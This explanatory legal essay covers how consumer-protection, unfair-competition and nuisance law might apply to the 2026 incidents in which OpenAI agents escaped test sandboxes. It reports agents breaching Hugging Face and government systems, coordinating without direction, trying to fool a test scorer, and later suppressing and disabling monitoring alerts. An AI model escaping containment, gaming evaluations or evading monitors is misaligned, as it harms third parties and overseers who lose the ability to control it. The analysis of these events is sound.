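# Legal instruments for containment failures in frontier AI systems

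## What a containment failure is and what the law would have to do

A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside the technical boundary its developer set. The boundary is usually a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a system under test away from outside networks. In July 2026, experimental systems belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Regulators had few laws written for such an event and turned mostly to older ones on consumer protection, unfair competition and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares).

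A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; statutes usually define the class by the computing power used in training. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction, and a single model can power thousands of agents at once. The sandboxes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide deck, and restrict their effects on the outside world. Internal use means training, testing or running a model inside the company that developed it, before or without public release.

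Loss of control is a wider category than containment failure. It covers any case in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, an agent that keeps deleting a customer's files after the customer has told it to stop is out of control, even though it has crossed no technical boundary.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. To see the models' full abilities, the company ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running in a test configuration, also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’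 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour jointly with METR. Both are AI evaluation groups, and neither took payment from OpenAI for the work.

On 8 July agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in software surrounding the test and reached the internet. From 7 to 13 July about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, helped each other through an improvised message board. The board carried some 70,000 messages and files, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

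Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, the first early on 9 July and the last on the afternoon of 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary in full. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, reported that most of the actions achieved nothing. The campaign lasted about four and a half days. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for roughly two and a half of those days, from 11 to 13 July, and some accounts give only the shorter figure.

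Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but the later investigation suggests a more complicated motive. Within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat. Judging by their recorded reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the cheating would pass. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to fool. No person directed any of this. Some agents declined to take part, and in reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the intrusion as "arguably unauthorized" while considering whether to go ahead.

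The agents gained considerable access but took less data. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, whose names suggest a connection to the test, and had read operational metadata about search queries. OpenAI adds, in a technical report published in August, that the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that reached users.

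Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how the company detected and stopped an autonomous AI system without outside help. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were by then breaking into the company's own research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder in its systems had taken them. Willison, a software developer who pieced together a timeline from an OpenAI presentation, highlights this detail. OpenAI disclosed the incident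 publicly on 21 July.

How OpenAI learned of the incident is now disputed. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, alleges that by the company's own account, OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. Both accounts are incomplete. OpenAI's monitoring caught agents on OpenAI's network six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, but it took the exchange with Hugging Face to connect them to the break-in.

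OpenAI has itself disclosed earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, and it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The company concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. It also found that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors of this kind before July but did not run them on this test, and anyone trying to show that the company was careless would start there.

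Most of this account relies on statements by the two companies. METR and Redwood Research had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach and the quality of the safeguards. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, validated key findings. The attorney general's further allegations, in a case that is still pending, include claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape, that it misled the public about its safeguards, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

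### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious case OpenAI has disclosed, but it was neither the first nor the last. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another case, which OpenAI had described the day before, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The Australian case took longer to surface. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates it to 18 June, when an agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI exercise got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal held private information from Medicare, the public health insurance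 scheme, but that the agent did not open individuals' medical records. OpenAI learned of the suspected breach in mid-August and notified Medicare on 10 September. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, its only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, and OpenAI apologised six days later. Its agents had also breached a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria, and had tried but failed to get into the US Department of Education's website.

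In September, OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" and, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

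Other developers have had the same trouble. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in April that an internal deployment of its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company realised this when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. In July Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three outside entities, which it has not named. It paused training late that month and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Meta reported that its agents had also hacked into a company.

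According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the developers in the Anthropic and Meta cases of that summer had given the agents internet access by mistake. These cases don't quite fit the definition, because the agents went beyond the boundary their developers meant to set but not necessarily beyond the one they had built. The difference doesn't matter to the affected company, but it might matter in court, because a plaintiff would probably find it easier to prove carelessness if the developer had left access open than if a safeguard had a flaw nobody knew about.

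Nobody outside the companies knows the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. That figure covers many kinds of unexpected behaviour, so it is a poor guide to how many outsiders the agents reached.

### From repair work to mass casualties

For Hugging Face, the damage was an expensive cleanup. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. Nobody was hurt. A breach of a health insurance portal is worse because a slightly different search might have exposed patients' records. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage.

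*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, divides this scale into named categories. Apollo reviewed 130 works, found that their definitions of loss of control varied widely, and sorted the scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events whose harm falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Based on what the companies have disclosed, every incident of 2026 counts as deviation.

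*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves "loss of control" for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The July incident does not meet this definition, because OpenAI regained control within days. The paper covers what governments would do in the extreme cases, including shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. A lawsuit is of little use at that point, so any legal measures have to take effect beforehand.

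The two ends of the scale are closer together than the difference in damage suggests. The agents targeted a software company because they guessed that it held material about their test. OpenAI's controls did not steer them to such a mild target. Safety engineers call this kind of incident a near miss because it caused little harm but could have caused much more, yet a law that measures seriousness by the damage done will treat it as trivial.

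### The dispute over what happened

OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought it was "possibly the first of its kind", and observers told Booth that it was the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, it was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

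The law professor Kate Klonick disagrees. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published by the legal outlet Lawfare eight days after OpenAI's announcement, she argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that an AI went rogue.

The charge of self-interest has some basis. OpenAI's announcement of the breach also encouraged security teams to apply for access to the company's cyber-capable models. The breach may not have been new, either. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and the security writer Bruce Schneier compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that was also an experiment that escaped the lab. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure".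 This one let the models connect to a service for downloading software, so in her view OpenAI had never sealed it. Nuclear plants, where she used to audit systems, often cut such connections physically.

Hype does not explain everything, though. The August findings of missed alerts and absent monitors are unflattering to OpenAI, and investigators whom OpenAI did not pay confirmed that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack that no one had ordered. The event probably involved both poor security and a new kind of behaviour.

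The choice of words still has legal consequences. If the agents did something nobody could have expected, OpenAI has some basis for a defence to a negligence claim, and the case for new rules on frontier models gets stronger. If this was a badly secured test, existing law may already cover much of it. California's attorney general has taken the second view, dismissing talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calling the attack predictable.

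### Five questions for any legal instrument

How much a given law can do about an event like this depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What triggers it? Some laws apply once a company has misled its customers, others once someone has entered a computer without permission. State reporting laws, as Booth describes them, start at a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The July incident involved a plain intrusion and no injuries, so the choice of trigger decides almost everything.

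2. Who owes the duty? OpenAI built the model, ran the test and maintained the sandbox, which makes July an easy case. With an agent on the market, the developer, the cloud host and the business using it may be three different firms. There is also the problem of internal use. The model that did most of the damage had no customers, and a duty that attaches only to sellers would miss it.

3. Does it act before harm or after? A licence or a security standard applies while the developer is still planning the test. Damages come later, often by years, and work on the next test only through the fear of paying.

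4. Who can enforce it? The candidates include the victim, a state attorney general, a federal agency, a prosecutor and, after the Australian breaches, a foreign government. Victims do not always want to. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly praised OpenAI's collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to its restricted cyber programme.

5. What is the remedy? It could be compensation, a civil penalty, a prison sentence, a compulsory report or a court order to change how a company runs its tests. In July OpenAI stopped the test itself, and by the 25th it had halted all training and use of the model responsible. Few of the available laws would let anyone force a developer to do the same within days.

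## Consumer-protection law: deceptive safety claims and unfair practices

After the Hugging Face breach, American regulators turned first to consumer-protection law. The main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress added those words in 1938 without listing the practices they covered, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since used them against fake cures, hidden fees and careless handling of credit card numbers. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a company in Hugging Face's position cannot sue under it.

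Each state also has its own statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). State attorneys general enforce these statutes, and in most states injured consumers can sue too. Many of the statutes copy Section 5 closely. Florida's requires judges to give "great weight" to FTC and federal court interpretations of Section 5. Others, including Alabama's, list specific forbidden practices and end with a general clause.

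Deception and unfairness have separate legal tests. A developer whose AI system escapes from an internal test could be liable for deception because of what it told its customers, or for unfairness because of what its conduct did to people.

### What the developer told its customers

The FTC set out the modern deception test in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any buyer lost money.

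In a deception case, the violation would be an earlier statement about safety made to people who use or pay for ChatGPT, and the escape would be evidence that the statement was false. This theory could apply even though the model that did most of the damage in July had no customers and the immediate victim was another technology company. Marketing is also clearly commerce, whether or not a court would say the same of testing.

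It is hard to find a safety statement specific enough to support a deception claim. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI the month before the breach quotes the company's claim that safety is "core to our mission". Courts usually dismiss such language as puffery, general self-praise that no reasonable buyer relies on.

Promises about procedure are riskier for a company because someone can check them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. A state relying on that wording would have to show that it still applied in July 2026 and that the research model had reached the "Critical" level. The California Attorney General's allegation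 that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight is more useful to a plaintiff. If OpenAI did say so, its failure to run its own monitors on the July test would be strong evidence that the claim was false.

In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose petrol tractors could shoot hot fuel out of the tank when a driver loosened the cap. The commission held that the company's failure to give an adequate warning was unfair but not deceptive, because it distinguished saying nothing from telling a half-truth. By that logic, a developer that advertises its careful testing but omits that its models escaped containment is more exposed to a deception claim than one that never mentions testing.

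This gives a cautious legal department an incentive to cut the company's safety pages down to generalities. Transparency laws such as California's limit how far a company can go, because they require large developers to publish safety plans.

Materiality is also open to dispute, since someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may not care that a different model escaped from a test. But the FTC doesn't limit materiality to how well a product works. It pursues false claims that goods are recycled or made in the United States, because some buyers care about this even when the goods are otherwise identical. A state could argue that some customers would likewise rather not pay a company that loses control of its agents. Businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their own systems have a more direct interest, especially since a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack.

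### Who the injured consumer is

The FTC can bring an unfairness case without showing that a company made a false statement. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which Congress enacted in 1994, the agency may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency may consider public policy but may not make it the main basis for its decision, so a general belief that escaped AI agents endanger society is not enough to support a case.

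Hugging Face paid for the cleanup, but it is unlikely to count as a consumer. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers when someone cheats them, but Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI in the episode. A month later, it was exploring a sale at a $13 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

The people who store data with Hugging Face are better candidates, and they need not be OpenAI's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness judgment against a website that let users create cheques without verifying that those users controlled the bank accounts. Many of the account holders who lost money had never dealt with the site.

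It is less clear how much Hugging Face's users lost. Ian Reynolds, the company's AI policy manager, told a Washington panel in August that the agents had read no datasets, models or other user records, MLex (2026) reported. His statement seems to conflict with Hugging Face's own finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, and with the company's earlier acknowledgement of access to internal datasets and several service credentials, which Knowles (2026) reported in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*. Even if the agents did access this data, none of the published accounts identifies a user who lost money or whose private information got out.

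The Australian health portal incident is closer to the kind of injury the statute describes. Section 5 can cover harm to people abroad if material conduct took place in the United States, so the victims' nationality would not necessarily defeat a claim. But the agent did not open individuals' medical records, so the FTC would again have to argue from harm that might have happened.

The other two parts of the legal test are easier for a regulator to prove. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided an attack by a model they had never heard of. OpenAI could fairly argue that everyone benefits when developers learn what their models can do before release, but a court would compare the test OpenAI ran with a safer version of it rather than with no test. The company already had monitors that could have caught the agents before the breach, and it is hard to see how consumers benefited from its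 leaving them off.

### The data-security precedents

No court has decided how Section 5 applies to an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The closest precedents concern companies that failed to keep hackers out.

Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it should have. Wyndham replied that it was itself the victim of a crime. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let the case go ahead, holding that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even when someone else is the more immediate cause. The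 parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security had been unfair.

Wyndham had also argued that the FTC should have told companies in advance what security it expected, but the court disagreed. The statute calls for a comparison between the likely harm and the cost of better protection, and a company that has suffered two break-ins has good reason to make that comparison. OpenAI similarly had warnings in May, June and early July. Its causation defence would also be weaker than Wyndham's, because no outside criminal came between its conduct and the damage.

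The analogy to *Wyndham* is limited because the people injured in that case were the hotel group's own guests, who had given it their card details. OpenAI held no data belonging to Hugging Face's users and had made them no promises. Hugging Face is the company in Wyndham's position, and a regulator who applied the precedent literally could start by asking whether Hugging Face's own security was adequate.

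*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) is more troubling for regulators. An employee at LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. A security firm downloaded the file, but the FTC had no proof that anyone had misused the information. The commission still found LabMD's practices unfair. It reasoned in part that a practice can be "likely" to cause substantial injury even when the probability is low, if the possible injury is large enough.

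That reading would suit AI containment well, because most escapes do little damage and the argument for controlling them rests on the rare one that could do a great deal. But in 2016, when the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order pending its decision, the judges doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. They did not settle the point in their final decision two years later. A regulator today might avoid the question by arguing that escapes are no longer improbable, given how many the developers disclosed in 2026, but it would be much harder to prove that a catastrophic escape is likely.

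LabMD won on the remedy, an FTC order to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court struck the order down because it didn't tell LabMD what to do or stop doing, so a judge could not have known when LabMD was in contempt. An order telling an AI developer to maintain reasonable containment would face the same objection. A ban on running offensive cyber tests with the developer's monitors switched off would probably survive, but such a specific rule could become outdated within a few model generations. State courts applying state statutes do not have to follow *LabMD*, which gives state attorneys general more room than the FTC has.

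### A stretch, or a flexible tool

Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether consumer-protection claims would work. Vivian Dong, programs director at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told MLex in August that a state might bring a false-advertising case by comparing OpenAI's public descriptions of its safety practices, including blog posts, with what it did. She acknowledged that such cases usually involve television or newspaper advertisements, but argued that OpenAI has made safety part of its brand, so a state could treat its public statements as messages to consumers.

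Alan Raul, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum and teaches at Harvard Law School, called the consumer-law strategy a "stretch". He argued that the test was internal and noncommercial and had no direct effect on consumers. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument, but "a wise judge would not accept it". Raul and Dong both thought that states might try public nuisance instead. However, Raul doubted that the July incident was a good test case for that either, because he saw no obviously significant damage beyond what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repair.

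Raul's objection is strong against an unfairness claim. The federal phrase "in or affecting commerce" is broad enough to cover a test that reaches another company over the internet, but the claim still requires injury to consumers. State laws can add another obstacle by defining trade or commerce as advertising, offering or distributing goods and services. A state would then have to argue that testing is a step in making a product for sale. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol supports that argument, but the involvement of the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, does not.

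The objection is much weaker against Dong's theory, because if the violation is a false statement to ChatGPT's customers, it doesn't matter whether the test was commercial or whether Hugging Face's users suffered. Raul could still argue that ordinary customers never read the blog posts or wouldn't have cared. Those are factual questions that a state could try to answer with surveys and sales documents.

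Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, takes a position between the two. He told MLex that consumer statutes are "most flexible" in the hands of state attorneys general, who can challenge a broad pattern of conduct without tying it to a particular consumer. Private plaintiffs face tighter limits. He pointed to the end of Alabama's list, which covers "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice" in trade or commerce. The word "unconscionable" might cover reckless testing even if OpenAI had not lied about it.

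Wilf-Townsend did not think this flexibility made new, specific laws unnecessary. He preferred that companies disclose their practices before a serious incident rather than after one. A UDAP case can punish a developer for breaking its promises, but it cannot set the technical standard it should have promised to meet.

### The first state investigations

On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of running the test "without reasonable controls or oversight" and of ignoring earlier warning signs (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but did not identify a statement that had misled anyone or a consumer who had been harmed.

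The states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them responsibly. None of these requests was a court order. OpenAI could face sanctions for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed, but it was free to refuse the request to stop testing.

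Alabama then issued a subpoena on 20 August under section 8-19-9 of its code, part of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, with answers due by 14 September. When the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced the subpoena four days later, Attorney General Steve Marshall called the breach an "AI lab leak" and said that states should protect consumers without giving up innovation or America's competitive position.

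The Alabama Attorney General's Office makes 16 requests in its *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). They cover the safety measures around the July test, how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, and any other case in which its models broke into a computer system. In another, the office asks OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. That could help investigators find witnesses, but it could also make employees nervous about speaking up. The 15-state letter's demand for whistleblower protection only partly addresses that worry.

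None of the requests mentions advertising or consumers, which is strange for a deceptive-practices investigation. A sensible explanation is that Alabama can already read OpenAI's public promises online but needs a subpoena to learn how OpenAI actually ran its tests, and a false-advertising case requires evidence of both. One request seeks evidence of harm to "any person", wherever that person lives. The Next Web identified the missing connection to Alabama as the obvious ground for a challenge by OpenAI.

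Ashley Taylor, a lawyer who advises companies facing state investigations, expected Alabama to share the answers with other attorneys general, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*. Even if Alabama never sues, it could supply evidence to a state with a more suitable statute.

### The federal investigation

The FTC had previously considered AI harms in a more ordinary setting. In a post written while Lina Khan was chair, FTC staff described speculation about human extinction as "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns" and insisted that existing law contains no exemption for AI.

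Their examples involved products that people had already encountered. The FTC had accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and of not reasonably testing it before or after installation. It had also challenged Evolv Technologies over its claims about an AI security scanner. The Rite Aid case shows that the FTC sees inadequate testing as a possible unfair practice, but the system in that case was already in use and had harmed people in the shops.

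In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, according to an Axios report cited by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The subpoenas covered security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. A deception case requires comparing a company's claims with its practices, and the FTC, unlike Alabama, asked for evidence of both.

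Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Axios also reported Anthropic's warning that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. If it does, it will have difficulty obtaining money for a first violation, so an order governing future conduct is more likely.

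### Why Florida has an easier case

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, five weeks before the agents escaped. The state Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the product encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters, collected children's data and gave users false information. No court has found OpenAI liable, but the claims fit consumer law fairly easily because OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, advertises it to families, and has millions of users in Florida, some of whom the state says it hurt.

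The state can therefore point to a product, a buyer, a sales message and an injury. In the Hugging Face case, ChatGPT's customers heard the safety claims, while Hugging Face and its users dealt with the intrusion. Florida also has stronger remedies than the FTC. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, public nuisance and deceptive practices, and reports that the state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. With millions of users, how a court counts violations could matter more than the penalty for each.

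Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their cases are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on children and other users, but they also cite the escaped agents. One complaint calls them "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that the risks were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking its testing was adequate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

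Arizona's complaint comes closest to the theory Dong described. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises it, one of the five groups of claims alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers about its failure to secure its test sandboxes and hid the resulting hacking incidents from them. Concealment may be difficult to prove for the July breach, which OpenAI disclosed publicly on 21 July. The allegation is stronger for incidents that OpenAI did not disclose until months later. Arizona would still need to show that OpenAI had said something that made its silence misleading, and that the missing information mattered to people choosing whether to use ChatGPT.

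Combining both kinds of claim in one lawsuit gives the states leverage that a case about Hugging Face alone would lack. They are seeking civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. They also filed separately, which would let them try the cases before local juries. Fortune reported that Meta had agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children to end a trial over teenagers' use of social media and settle claims by nearly every state. OpenAI could similarly accept limits on its tests as part of a settlement over harm to ChatGPT's users, without a court deciding whether consumer law covers an escaped agent.

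## The California lawsuits: unfair competition and public nuisance

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the escaped agents in San Francisco Superior Court (*People v. OpenAI Foundation*). He relies on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had used the UCL in the same court to seek a much broader order, one that would stop five companies from developing new AI models.

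OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so California, unlike Alabama, has no difficulty connecting the test to the state. It also doesn't need an injured consumer, whereas the FTC would. Both lawsuits are at a very early stage. Defendants in California have 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's first formal answer to the state is not due before mid-December.

### What the state alleges

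The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could become destructive or deceptive to finish a task. The state says the company put safeguards on the models it released but deliberately left them off models in training and testing. OpenAI has conceded that it did this in the July test. The parties will argue over whether the sandbox and monitoring were adequate for models without those safeguards.

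The state also alleges that OpenAI had plenty of warning. The company had discussed the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and its agents were allegedly already misusing other people's resources in the weeks before the breach. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports the state's claim that in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. If the state can prove that OpenAI's agents caused this, OpenAI's tests were already affecting third parties two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

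California's deception claim concerns what OpenAI said about its precautions. The company said it had robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to keep models from doing damage outside them. The state alleges that OpenAI was meanwhile violating its own internal policies and continuing tests its safeguards could not contain. Bonta also cites a more recent disclosure, from early October, in which OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

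California claims that OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had disclosed only 28 of them, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). The gap looks bad for a company that has promised openness, but it doesn't prove that the undisclosed incidents were break-ins, because an agent can slip out of its developer's control without reaching anyone else's computer. The state would have to show how many of those incidents reached one. It says it cannot yet do so because OpenAI has stonewalled its investigation, an accusation that Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports.

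Bonta wants the court to end the alleged nuisance, change how OpenAI operates and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven UCL violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which a 2023 California statute lets the attorney general seek even where no customer is owed a refund. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the research model that did most of the damage in July had never brought in any money. The state would probably have to trace the money through products that benefited from the testing, or through customers who believed the safety claims.

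### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be targeting one company for a problem all the leading developers had found in their own models. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own agents. But a company that violates the UCL can't usually escape liability by showing that its rivals violated it too, and prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to sue first. Pointing to rivals may even hurt OpenAI. The state's central claim is that the July attack was foreseeable, and that is harder to dispute if every major developer had already identified the problem.

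OpenAI can make a stronger argument that its actions since then leave nothing for a court to order. California judges generally won't issue an injunction against conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to resume. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company's August promises of more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. The state can reply that the October disclosure about disabled monitoring suggests the August measures had not solved the problem.

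### The three branches of the UCL

The UCL covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", so the state can win by proving any one of the three. The phrase "business act or practice" weakens Raul's objection to other states' consumer claims, that an internal test isn't commerce. The UCL does not require a sale, and a company that tests a model to build better products is doing business in the ordinary sense.

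California courts say that the unlawful branch "borrows" violations of other laws. If a business broke another statute, a regulation or even a court-made rule, a plaintiff can seek the UCL's own remedies for that violation, even when the other law gives the plaintiff no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company use the UCL against a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute involved gave it no such right. Attorney General Bonta's office uses the same method in very different cases, such as *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.*, where it combines the UCL with Civil Code provisions on computer code for 3D-printed guns.

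A plaintiff suing over a containment failure under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) would most obviously borrow the statutes against computer intrusion and the false-statement rule in SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. A public nuisance can also count as an unlawful practice. The plaintiff must prove every element of the borrowed law. If a computer-crime statute applies only to someone who knowingly enters a system without permission, the plaintiff in a UCL claim must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

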